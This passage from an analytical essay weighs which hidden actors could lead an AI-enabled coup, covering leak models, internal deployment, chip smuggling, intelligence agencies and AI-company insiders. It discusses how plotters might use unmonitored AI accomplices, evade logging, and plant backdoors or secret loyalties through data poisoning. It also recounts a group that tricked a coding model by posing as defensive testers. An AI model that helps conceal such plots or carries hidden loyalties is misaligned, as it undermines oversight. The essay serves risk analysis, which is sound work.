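| 500 | 1.0% | 44% |
| 70 | 0.14% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 0.6% |

Reducing the group from 5,000 to 5 makes exposure far less likely with either value. Replacing most members of a group of 70 with AI systems helps mainly if people are as likely to leak as the higher value implies, in which case it lowers the risk of exposure from 8% to 0.6%. At the lower value, a group of 70 is already very safe, so the replacement would hardly improve its secrecy.

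Three cases are too few to show how likely conspiracies are to leak. Grimes acknowledged that studying exposed conspiracies might make p, the yearly chance that any one member reveals the secret, too high, because secrets that never came out are missing from the sample. He thought his high headcounts more than made up for this. For PRISM he counted the NSA's entire staff, although probably only a small part of it knew about the programme. If only 300 people had known, p would have been about 100 times higher. In PLOS One's *Reader Comments* (2016), one critic called the values "completely unsupportable". The cases also involved employees of government agencies, who were not risking execution for treason. That risk might keep a coup plotter quiet, or it might persuade him to betray the others before somebody betrayed him.

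The original paper also had a mathematical error. For groups that shrink over time, its formula gave a chance of exposure that could rise and then fall as conspirators died, which is impossible because an exposed secret can't become secret again. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced that formula with one that adds up the risk over time. The version for a constant number of people didn't change, so the figures in the table still hold.

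The corrected version shows why the timing matters when a plotter replaces his accomplices. If 5,000 people know about a plot for two years and only five know for the next three, the lower value of p gives about a 4% chance of exposure over the five years, nearly all of it from the first two. This assumes that the other 4,995 never talk after they leave, but dismissed accomplices may have more reason to talk than before. A plotter therefore gains much more by replacing people before he starts than by dismissing them afterwards.

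### AI accomplices that refuse or keep records

Grimes's model assumes that each person is an independent source of leaks, which would be wrong for copies of the same AI model. If one copy agrees or refuses to help with a coup, most of the others probably will too, so a thousand copies are more like one accomplice than a thousand. A plotter who asks a colonel about a coup gives something away, but he may be able to ask an unmonitored copy of a model safely, deleting the conversation if he dislikes the answer.

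AI accomplices may be riskier for a plotter than human ones if someone does monitor the model. People who plot in person can avoid writing anything down, but a full log of their conversations with an AI system would record the planning word for word. Forethought recommends that AI projects log and review internal use, and that they train models to refuse to help anyone get around security or insert secret loyalties.

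Reviewers could still miss a plot in the logs because its steps can look legitimate. Lobbying is legal, and an engineer has to find a security flaw to fix it, just as an attacker has to find it to exploit it. Forethought warns that some misuse may be recognisable only as a pattern across many sessions. It also thinks a company head could get an exemption from monitoring.

A junior employee would find it much harder to get such an exemption, so AI accomplices might do more to conceal leaders than to conceal the actors whom the rankings are accused of neglecting. In the earlier example, silence lowered a company head's score from 10% to 2.2%, below a covert faction's 4.5%, because he had an 80% chance of being detected. If AI accomplices cut that chance to 20%, his score would fall only to 8.2% and he would rank first again.

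### Models that outsiders never see

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, predicts that the most advanced AI systems will first be deployed internally, meaning that only the company that developed them can use them, and that some may never be released. A company can use such systems to speed up its own research, and it may prefer not to show its rivals what it has. Stix and colleagues warn that this could allow a company to accumulate power undetected. They also acknowledge that there is very little public information about how companies use their internal systems, so outsiders cannot tell how large the hidden advantage is.

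Forethought noted in 2025 that companies already used models internally for months before releasing them. If AI begins to speed up AI research, a lead of a few months could become enormous.

The restricted release of Claude Mythos in spring 2026 shows how much outsiders depend on what a company chooses to tell them. Anthropic considered the model, which could find and exploit software flaws on its own, too dangerous for general release. It limited access to its own staff, a few customers, and organisations that would use the model to strengthen their defences. People could debate this decision because Anthropic had announced the model, but a company that wanted to seize power would have good reason to keep such a model secret.

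New laws have made it harder for AI developers to stay completely silent. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It requires them to publish safety information and report serious incidents, and it prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. The largest developers must also send state officials summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed laws in the United States and the European Union and found that most could be read as covering internal deployment.

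These rules restrict deception more than they restrict withholding information. A company can summarize a model's risks without listing everything the model can do, and state officials would be relying on the company's own assessment. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million, which would do little to deter someone who expected to control the government. But the reporting duties could make a plot harder to keep secret, because the plotter would have to deceive the staff who write the reports or bring them into the plot.

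### Tracing chips and electricity

A large data centre is much harder to hide than what its models can do. Training the most advanced models takes large clusters of specialised chips, vast amounts of electricity and sophisticated cooling, as Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* explains. An article in War on the Rocks calls monitoring computing resources "moderately transparent" because data centres and their power sources are visible.

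The research group Epoch AI uses satellite images, among other sources, to find large American data centres and estimate their capacity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which draws on that project, recommends using such images to independently check what companies publish about themselves.

According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warned that a site's real cooling capacity could be twice or half what its method estimates, and that the method might miss obscure sites, particularly those using less than 100 megawatts. A 100-megawatt site could run around 70,000 Nvidia H100s, the chip researchers often use as a unit of computing power, if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment.

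Epoch AI estimated that its separate database of AI chip clusters covered only 10–20% of the world total by computing power as of early 2025. The database covered 43% of Meta's computing power and none of Apple's. A cluster's absence from the database was therefore very weak evidence that the cluster didn't exist.

Chips can also disappear on the way to their users. Despite US export restrictions on advanced AI chips, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting contain evidence of nearly 300,000, or about 45% of the median.

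Other investigations show how uncertain these totals are. CNAS (2025), a study from a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, but gave a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Part of its evidence came from sellers' claims about their stock. C4ADS (2026), by a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used procurement and trade records to trace particular deals. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, and identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million.

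Smuggling on this scale is good evidence that someone could obtain many chips without permission. It is weaker evidence that someone could run a large secret project, because hundreds of separate deals are easier to hide than one building where all the chips run.

### How large a covert project could be

The most relevant estimates come from studies of how a country might cheat on an AI treaty. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a deal, called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Its supporting analysis, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, considers a Chinese effort to divert chips that begins a year before the deal. It estimates that, if both countries acted competently, China could obtain 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence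 of cheating. The median project would have 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of later detection.

The covert project in the scenario itself is smaller, with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. The team thinks a project of that size would very probably be found, but is less sure without future technology such as reliable lie detectors. It also says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that considerable uncertainty remains.

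In their summary of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argues in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* that a secret project spread over many small sites would be highly unlikely to stay secret, because inspectors who found one site could follow the evidence to the rest. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* finds that cloud companies could probably detect customers who split up their work on rented computers to avoid regulation.

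A less optimistic paper, quoted in the discussion of *Is a pause enforceable*, concludes that inspectors could not completely rule out hidden sites with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents. This conflicts less with the other estimates than it seems to, since 100,000 would be only 0.05% of the scenario's worldwide total. A hidden project might therefore be large enough to worry about but still far behind the leading companies. The AI Futures Project and MIRI both propose treaties that would fail if cheating were easy, which is a reason to treat their optimism with some caution.

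A covert faction could probably hide less computing power than China could. China controls its own power grid, customs service and planning offices, while a private group would have to deceive the people who run them. But these estimates mostly assume a treaty with inspectors looking for violations. Without one, a faction might register its data centre as an ordinary business and attract no attention.

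Better algorithms could also make tracing less useful. If a project that now needs 100,000 H100s could get the same result with 10,000, its power needs would fall from about 140 megawatts to 14, well below the size Epoch AI expects to find reliably. Plan A limits progress in algorithms more than growth in computing power, partly because new algorithms can spread to a covert project and chips can't.

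### Working through a visible institution

A hidden group that can't build its own leading AI project could try to steal a model or download a public one, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. But the government and other companies would have the same model or a better one, and Forethought argues that a small group would struggle to take over a country if everyone had access to similar capabilities. To gain a decisive advantage, the group would probably have to work through a company or state that already has the computing power.

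This is a good reason to keep AI companies and governments high on the list, but it doesn't show who inside them would act. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 of every 100 AI-enabled coups would go through a leading AI company or a government, and that the head of the institution would lead 60 of those 95. Analysts would then be right to watch these institutions, but if they watched only the heads, they would miss the people leading the other 35.

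Tracing chips is also little help against someone who misuses an existing project. If a plotter diverts 1% of a company's million H100s for a month, he can use 10,000 chips without buying any. Satellite images of the data centre would look the same, and the company's electricity use might not change. Only internal records would show what he had done.

A secret army might start with factories that everyone can see. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company openly builds a huge industrial base run by robots and earns trillions of dollars. When the government tries to break up the company, its head orders the robots to make small drones, which he uses to seize power. Outsiders could have counted every factory beforehand without learning what he would do with them, and he might not have decided until the government acted.

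Diverting 10,000 chips would be much easier for the head of a company than for one of its engineers. An engineer would have to explain to his colleagues why their work had slowed, or disguise his use as part of an approved project. The head could assign the chips to a confidential project and let everyone else assume it was legitimate.

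## Intelligence agencies and AI company insiders as candidates

A hidden group that has to work through a company or a state could most easily start inside one. Intelligence agencies already use some of the strongest AI models, and the staff of AI companies build those models. Both groups are therefore good cases for testing the criticism that rankings underrate actors outsiders can't observe.

Officials or reputable reporters have documented some facts about these actors. Analysts have to infer others from what the actors are able to do, and most of what matters about their motives is unknown. Most of the evidence about access to AI concerns whole agencies, but a coup would need a director or a faction with a plan of its own, so it helps to consider agencies, their directors and their internal factions separately.

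### Which models the agencies can use

More is known about the NSA than about any other service. In April 2026 Axios reported that the agency was using Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model. Anthropic had publicly named only 12 of the roughly 40 organisations with access. The NSA was among the unnamed organisations, according to one source cited in *US' NSA Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (Kanchwala, 2026), so the public learned about its access from anonymous sources.

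The Financial Times later reported that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the NSA to adapt Mythos, and that the agency was using it for offensive cyber operations. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* notes that it was unclear whether the engineers were helping with live operations. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report. There is good evidence that the agency has access to Mythos, but it is much less certain how the agency uses it.

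Since then, the agency has gained a formal role. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary programme in which developers give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The NSA's director controls the classified decision about which models qualify, according to The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*. The government can also help developers choose the trusted partners, and Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that the order sets no criteria for this choice. In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

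A thirty-day head start puts the NSA ahead of the public and most other organisations, but not ahead of the company that developed the model. If developers still use their models internally for months before release, as Forethought reported in 2025, their executives and engineers will have had access to a new model for longer than the NSA has.

In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that within the next couple of years the agency would build AI co-workers into its analytic platforms to help draft key judgements. Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, warns that such a system could influence what officials believe by choosing which reports to summarise and which to leave out. The people who control the system would also have that influence, whether they worked at the agency or at the company that trained the model.

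The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos* reports, citing Axios, that Britain's intelligence services have access to Mythos through the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. That route suggests they use it more for testing and defence than for hacking, but this is an inference.

Public evidence about China is much scarcer. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations and citizens to assist the state's intelligence work, so its intelligence services can presumably demand access to any Chinese company's models. In June 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was supporting China's military and intelligence operations. Chinese operators have also used American models by posing as ordinary customers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed the Chinese state had sponsored had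 used its Claude Code tool in attacks on about 30 organisations. The group had told the model that it was doing defensive security tests. It is unknown whether China's intelligence services have more capable models than the ones its companies release.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new White House group called the Super Intelligence Force. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) lists the other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary for research. As director, Clayton coordinates all the American intelligence agencies, but he had held the post only since August. Financial Express' *Who is Jay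 Clayton?* says he spent most of his career in corporate law and financial regulation and then worked as a federal prosecutor.

The group adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. It also agreed to commission a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, and that Michael would build a system for AI companies to report hacks and other incidents to the government. Two days later, Clayton said that the group was considering making such reports mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, found that people in Washington mostly approved of his early work.

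On 3 December, officials from the group met six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord in September. As a result, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to aim for independent board committees to review their compliance by the end of January 2027.

These arrangements could give intelligence and defence officials more opportunities to misuse their positions. Through a reporting system, they would learn which models had misbehaved, and which had broken into other systems, well before the public did. But there is no public evidence that Clayton or his colleagues intend such misuse. Trump appointed Clayton openly and can dismiss him, so the new powers probably strengthen the president more than they help the agencies act against him. Clayton is also now one of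 the most visible officials in AI policy, so the career staff who receive the incident reports would be a better example of hidden actors.

Outsiders are getting less information from the government's civilian testers. The small Commerce Department centre that assesses AI models has stopped publishing its research, and officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Some critics fear officials could alter or suppress its findings, while others think closer ties to the president could bring it more money and attention. If classified testing at the NSA replaces public testing, outsiders will find it harder to notice when an agency or a president gains an unusual advantage.

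### How long agencies have hidden their conduct

The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry, reported in 1976 on what American intelligence agencies had been doing at home. The CIA had opened nearly 250,000 letters between 1953 and 1973. Three telegraph companies had given the NSA and its predecessors copies of millions of private telegrams over about 30 years. From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran COINTELPRO, a secret programme to disrupt political groups, and tried to destroy the reputation of Martin Luther King Jr.

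COINTELPRO became public because burglars broke into a small FBI office in Pennsylvania in 1971 and sent its files to newspapers. The Church Committee found that agencies had sometimes hidden such activities from the officials responsible for supervising them. This is good evidence that an agency can break the law for decades, with many people involved, before the public finds out.

Technical secrets can also last a long time, even when experts are looking for them. In 2015 the Russian security company Kaspersky Lab described a hacking operation it called the Equation Group, which had been active since at least 2001 and possibly since 1996. The hackers could rewrite the software built into hard drives, so their access survived even if the disk was erased. Kaspersky identified about 500 victims but thought there might have been tens of thousands, because the malicious software could delete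 itself. The company did not name the country responsible, but a former NSA employee told Reuters that its analysis was correct, and researchers widely attribute the operation to the NSA.

If a secret programme had an independent 10% chance of exposure each year, it would have a 12% chance of lasting 20 years and a 4% chance of lasting 30. At 3% a year, those chances would be 54% and 40%. The long-running American programmes fit the lower rate better, but they are famous partly because they lasted so long. Nobody knows how many similar programmes collapsed in their first year, so the true yearly rate could be higher than these cases suggest.

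How hard a secret is to keep also depends on whom it is kept from. The Equation Group's targets were mostly abroad, and an agency can hide from foreign security companies while keeping its own government informed. In March 2013 the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, told a Senate hearing that the NSA did not "wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. Senators on the intelligence committee already knew about its bulk collection of telephone records, but the public did not until Edward Snowden leaked a court order three months later. A coup plotter would have to hide from the president and the committees as well as the public, which is harder than keeping most of these programmes secret was.

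None of these operations was an attempt to seize power. COINTELPRO comes closest, since it secretly interfered in domestic politics, but it was meant to protect the existing order. The record therefore suggests that misconduct by agencies is unlikely to be detected, but it doesn't provide a base rate for coups by agencies.

### Why agencies might belong low on the list

The Church Committee's findings provide a reason to rank intelligence agencies below heads of state. The committee found that administrations from Franklin Roosevelt's to Richard Nixon's had used the agencies for political purposes. A parallel House inquiry, the Pike Committee, concluded that the CIA had been "utterly responsive" to the president. If agencies usually abuse their powers on behalf of rulers, much of the danger they pose is already included in the head of state's score, and including it in the agencies' score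 too would count it twice.

Some intelligence chiefs, however, have tried to seize power themselves. In August 1991 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB, helped lead a coup attempt against Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president who had appointed him. The coup collapsed within three days, and the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. Chun Doo-hwan succeeded from a similar position in South Korea. Kryuchkov needed officers who would obey him, but AI systems might one day remove that need.

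Oversight of intelligence agencies is stronger than it was before 1976. Both houses of Congress now have permanent intelligence committees, a special court reviews some surveillance requests, and inspectors general investigate from inside the agencies. These bodies make it riskier to give an illegal order, but they depend heavily on what the agencies tell them, and an agency may interfere with them directly. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that five CIA employees had improperly accessed computers used by Senate staff investigating the agency. The executive order of June 2026 brought the agencies closer to AI companies without creating broader protections for privacy or civil liberties, according to Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*.

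Rival services also watch one another. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, and a plot inside one might attract the attention of another, particularly the FBI, which is responsible for catching spies. This protection fails if the plotters are spread across several services, as members of Italy's P2 lodge were.

Officers in each agency usually learn only what they need for their own work, so a plotter may not know whom to recruit in other departments or what those colleagues can do. The same restrictions stop honest colleagues from asking about a secret project. AI could upset this balance, because the people who control a system with access to many departments' reports would have a wider view than most officers. This is an inference from the CIA's plans, since nobody outside the agency knows how much information its AI co-workers will be able to access.

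The NSA's dependence on outside companies is easier to document. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic said this forced it to withdraw the models from everyone (Associated Press, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*, 2026). Later that month, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026). The restrictions ended on 30 June, but the commerce secretary reserved the right to reimpose them (TechCentral, *Washington backs down on Anthropic AI export curbs*).

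An agency that relied on such a model for a coup could lose it as soon as the company or the White House became suspicious. The president's officials, not the spies, had the power to cut off access, which is another reason to rank the head of state higher. This argument is weaker if an agency has secretly kept a copy of a model to run on its own computers, and public reports don't establish whether any agency has done so.

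These objections apply mainly to an agency acting as a whole. A faction of 20 officers might feel no loyalty to the president and attract little attention from rival services. But it would control far fewer resources than the agency, and it would be exposed if it asked for too many. Its motive is unknown by definition, and the agency's general loyalty and history of misconduct are of little help in estimating it.

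### Executives, technical staff and foreign recruits

AI company insiders differ widely in their prospects of seizing power. Executives have documented authority over staff and security controls, but there is no documented evidence that they want to use it against the state.

Technical staff have less authority but closer contact with the models. An outside attacker who wants to plant a backdoor has to put malicious text on the internet and hope that the developer's filters miss it. An employee can study the filters first, or alter the private data used in post-training, which Banerjee and Aarne suspect companies vet less carefully. They cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of several sizes, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In another attack, called Phantom Transfer, an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned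 data even after being told exactly how the attack worked.

Technical staff therefore have the means to plant a backdoor. That they could plant a loyalty that would help someone take over a government is still inferred from expected progress in AI. The law may also deter them less than it deters spies. Banerjee and Aarne say the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. But as far as they know, nobody has tested in court whether the main American anti-hacking law covers employees who tamper with a model they are allowed to use.

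An engineer who planted a loyalty in an AI system would still have to turn it into political power. A president can issue orders through his office, and a company head can negotiate with ministers and generals. Hardly anyone would accept orders from an unknown engineer, so he would probably have to rule through somebody else or rely on AI-controlled forces that would follow his orders regardless of who he is. This is a strong reason to rank an individual engineer below his employer as a future ruler, even if the engineer could tamper with the system more easily.

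Insiders working for foreign governments have the best record of avoiding discovery. Graves describes how Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow for more than two decades while working in the FBI's counterintelligence division. The FBI identified him with material from a Russian source, not through routine monitoring. At the CIA, Aldrich Ames passed polygraph tests while living far beyond his apparent income. Kim Philby, a Soviet agent in Britain's MI6, rose to lead its section for countering Soviet spies.

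A foreign service could gain an agent in a position like Philby's by recruiting the person who tests an AI company's models for secret loyalties. That person could help conceal a secret loyalty and learn which colleagues were suspicious. No public case shows that this has happened. The recruit might act out of money, ideology or fear, but the foreign service's motive would matter more, and such services usually gain more from years of quiet access than from a risky attempt to change the government.

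### Why organisations misjudge insiders

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), by the nuclear security scholars Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, draws ten lessons from past failures. The first is that leaders should not assume that serious insider problems happen only in other organisations. Background checks don't solve the problem, partly because people change after they are hired and can be blackmailed or deceived. Warning signs often lead to no action, since people are slow to suspect a colleague they like and may suffer for reporting him.

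Bunn and Sagan also warn against assuming that insiders always act alone. Many security rules require two people to be present, which offers no protection if the two are working together. In 1984, two of Indira Gandhi's Sikh bodyguards killed her, a few months after the Indian army attacked the holiest Sikh shrine. She had rejected advice to remove Sikhs from her guard.

According to Bunn and Sagan, every theft of weapons-usable nuclear material whose circumstances are known involved an insider. That supports taking insiders seriously, but authorities never established the circumstances of some thefts. Their *A Worst Practices Guide* shows how organisations misjudge insiders, but it deliberately collects failures, so it can't show how often this happens.

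The anthrax investigation shows that investigators can struggle to find the right insider even when they are looking for one. In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Early public speculation centred on al-Qaeda and Iraq, but investigators came to suspect an American scientist with access to dangerous germs.

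In August 2002 the attorney general publicly called Steven Hatfill a "person of interest". Hatfill had worked at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He was innocent, and in 2008 the government agreed to a settlement worth about $5.8 million. By then the FBI had begun to suspect Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the same laboratory who had helped it examine one of the letters. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing charges. The FBI concluded that he had acted alone and closed the case in 2010.

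Bunn and Sagan note that Ivins had described paranoid and delusional thoughts in emails to a colleague, yet he kept his access to anthrax. In 2011 a panel of behavioural experts concluded that his medical history should have disqualified him from a security clearance. But no court tested the case against him, and a National Research Council review that year found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax used in the attacks had come from.

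If the FBI was right, investigators had identified the correct kind of suspect within a year but took several more years to find the right person. An accurate ranking of classes can therefore give investigators little help in choosing among individuals. The case is also a reason not to simply shift suspicion towards insiders, since investigators did that when they pursued Hatfill. The FBI believed that Ivins wanted to revive support for his work on an anthrax vaccine. If so, even an attack on two senators had nothing to do with a wish to rule.

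### Insider cases at AI companies

Early on 14 May 2025, someone at Elon Musk's company xAI changed the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, which is the set of written instructions the model receives before each conversation. Grok then began telling users about claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else. xAI said the change was unauthorised and that whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

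This is the clearest case of an insider secretly altering what a widely used AI system told people about politics. The change was clumsy, and users noticed within hours because the answers had nothing to do with their questions. A more careful change might have lasted much longer. xAI did not name the person responsible, so outsiders cannot tell how senior that person was or what they were trying to achieve.

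Starting in May 2022, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres into a notes application on his work laptop, turned them into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Meanwhile, he was working with two technology companies in China, one of which he had founded. Google learned in December 2023 that he had presented himself as that company's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing, and then discovered the uploads. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

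Ding copied files in a way that Google's monitoring missed for more than a year, and he gave himself away by promoting his company. Prosecutors showed that he had intended to benefit the Chinese state, but they did not need to show that a Chinese intelligence service had recruited him. He looks more like an entrepreneur who hoped for government support than a spy like Hanssen or Philby.

In a newer case, American prosecutors charged three engineers (two sisters and the husband of one of them) in February 2026 with stealing trade secrets from Google and other technology companies. The files concerned the security of computer processors, and prosecutors allege that some of them reached Iran. They also say that the defendants photographed computer screens, which would avoid the records left by a file transfer. If the allegations are true, the case fits Bunn and Sagan's warning about insiders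 who work together.

None of these cases was a bid for political power. Ding and the three engineers faced charges over stolen information, and the Grok change interfered with what a chatbot said. The cases are evidence that insiders can get around an AI company's controls, which helps in judging their means and opportunity, but they are almost no evidence of how many insiders would want to stage a coup. They probably also overrepresent careless insiders relative to skilled ones.

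### The groups compared

The table gives the strongest and weakest point of each group as a candidate for leading an AI-enabled coup.

| Group | Strongest point | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agency as a whole | Access to frontier models and long experience of secrecy (documented) | Usually serves the ruler and depends on outside AI companies (documented) |
| Faction inside an agency | Colleagues are used to not asking questions (inferred) | Few resources of its own (inferred); motive unknown |
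| Company executives | Authority over models, staff and security controls (documented) | Public attention (documented); motive unknown |
| Technical staff | Direct access to training (documented) | No public authority to turn tampering into power (inferred) |
| Foreign recruits | Decades of undetected spying inside intelligence agencies (documented) | Their employers probably gain more from access than from a coup (inferred) |

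The most secretive groups tend to have the least independent power, which is a reason other than publicity to keep executives and heads of state at the top of the rankings. This argument is weaker if members of different groups cooperate, because one group's strength can make up for another's weakness. For example, a faction inside an agency could recruit an engineer to alter a model that the army uses, and the faction's officers would know whom the soldiers were likely to obey.

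Such a partnership would also be easier to expose, because officers and engineers work under different monitoring systems and would have to communicate across both. The engineer might report the officer's approach to his company's security team, or the team might already be watching him for ordinary theft.

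## Methods for correcting a ranking, and how they overshoot

Intelligence analysts, whose job includes assessing hidden actors, have developed step-by-step procedures called structured analytic techniques to catch mistakes in their own reasoning. Four of these could help correct a ranking of power-seekers that places hidden actors too low: the deception checklist, the key assumptions check, the analysis of competing hypotheses, and red teaming. But an analyst who has learned to expect concealment may start to see it in every gap in the evidence, and some famous intelligence failures came from that habit.

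### What each technique does

The deception checklist helps an analyst decide how far to trust a report. Heuer and Randolph Pherson, another former intelligence officer, describe it in their handbook, *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis*. The analyst takes a report he is inclined to believe and considers who might want to mislead him. He asks whether that person has the motive, opportunity and means to deceive, which are different from those needed to seize power. He also asks whether that person has deceived others before or could manipulate the analyst's sources, and whether independent evidence supports the report.

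Suppose an AI company claims that its unreleased model is bad at hacking. The company would benefit from less scrutiny, it ran the only tests, and nobody outside the company can repeat them. An analyst using the checklist would have reason not to rely on the claim, but couldn't conclude that it is false, because the checklist questions would have the same answers for an honest company with an unreleased model.

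In a key assumptions check, an analyst takes a judgement he already holds and writes down everything that would have to be true for it to stand. He then asks why he believes each item and what could make it false, and ends up with a short list of the assumptions that matter most. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) uses the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002 as an example. Many people assumed the sniper was a white man acting alone and driving a white van, but the attackers were a Black man and a Black teenager in a blue car. For a ranking that puts company heads first, the check might expose an assumption that nobody else has a copy of the best model.

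Heuer developed the analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, to stop analysts from settling on one explanation and collecting support for it. The analyst draws a table with the possible explanations along the top and the evidence down the side. He marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation, and sets aside evidence that fits them all equally well. He then prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, regardless of how much evidence supports it. Finally, he checks whether the answer depends on one or two doubtful items and lists future events that would change his mind.

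Analysts tend to drop a hypothesis when they see no evidence for it, but a competent deceiver would leave very little evidence. Heuer therefore advised analysts to keep deception on their list of hypotheses until they had disproved it, or at least until they had searched systematically and found nothing.

This is good advice about which explanations to consider, but it works badly with ACH's scoring rule. An intelligence agency's refusal to discuss its AI systems is consistent with a secret plot, but so is inviting inspectors in, provided the analyst thinks the visit is staged. A sufficiently well-hidden plot never has any evidence against it, so it can win the comparison however unlikely it was at the start.

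In red teaming, a group plays the adversary. They start with what is known about the adversary's resources, habits and constraints, and write the plan or memos the adversary might produce. This helps estimate means. For example, a red team could work out whether 20 officers with access to one military AI system could get the army to obey them, or where their plan would fail. It can't show that any real officers want to try. A detailed plan may also make the plot seem more likely than it is, because the plot becomes easier to imagine.

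### Do the techniques work?

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested ACH on 50 analysts in training at a British intelligence organisation. Half of them, chosen at random, received a half-day of ACH training, and the rest used whatever method they liked. Each analyst had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population, 12 facts about the man, such as the language he spoke, and how common each fact was in each tribe. The correct answer was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%, although the Dengo tribe was larger.

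The trained analysts did hardly any better than the others. Of the 25 who used ACH, 9 chose the right tribe (36%), compared with 8 of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer (33%). Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The experiment gave no sign of a large benefit, but it was too small to rule out a modest one.

ACH did change how the analysts worked. Of the 25 trained analysts, 20 considered how well each fact distinguished between the tribes, compared with 8 of the 25 untrained analysts, and 15 checked how sensitive their conclusion was to a change in assumptions, compared with 1. But only 3 of the trained analysts used the base rates, which were the tribes' shares of the population, compared with 13 of the untrained analysts. ACH has no step for base rates, so the training may have led analysts to leave them out. This is a serious weakness in a method for judging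 plotters, because the base rate is often the main reason to think an actor with something to hide is not planning a coup.

Most of the trained analysts also failed to follow the method. Only five relied solely on the evidence against each tribe, as ACH requires, and nine reached a conclusion that didn't match their own tables. The experiment is therefore a better test of ACH as analysts use it than of ACH as Heuer designed it. It also didn't test ACH against deception, because the analysts knew that the captured man had taken a truth serum and that all their information was accurate. Dhami and colleagues see no reason to expect a method that didn't help with such a tidy problem to help with a messier one.

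Another experiment used less reliable evidence. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2020), Karvetski and Mandel asked 227 people to judge six cases with evidence of varying quality. Those who used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) were no better than the others at giving mutually consistent probabilities, and they gave weight to evidence that did little to distinguish between the hypotheses.

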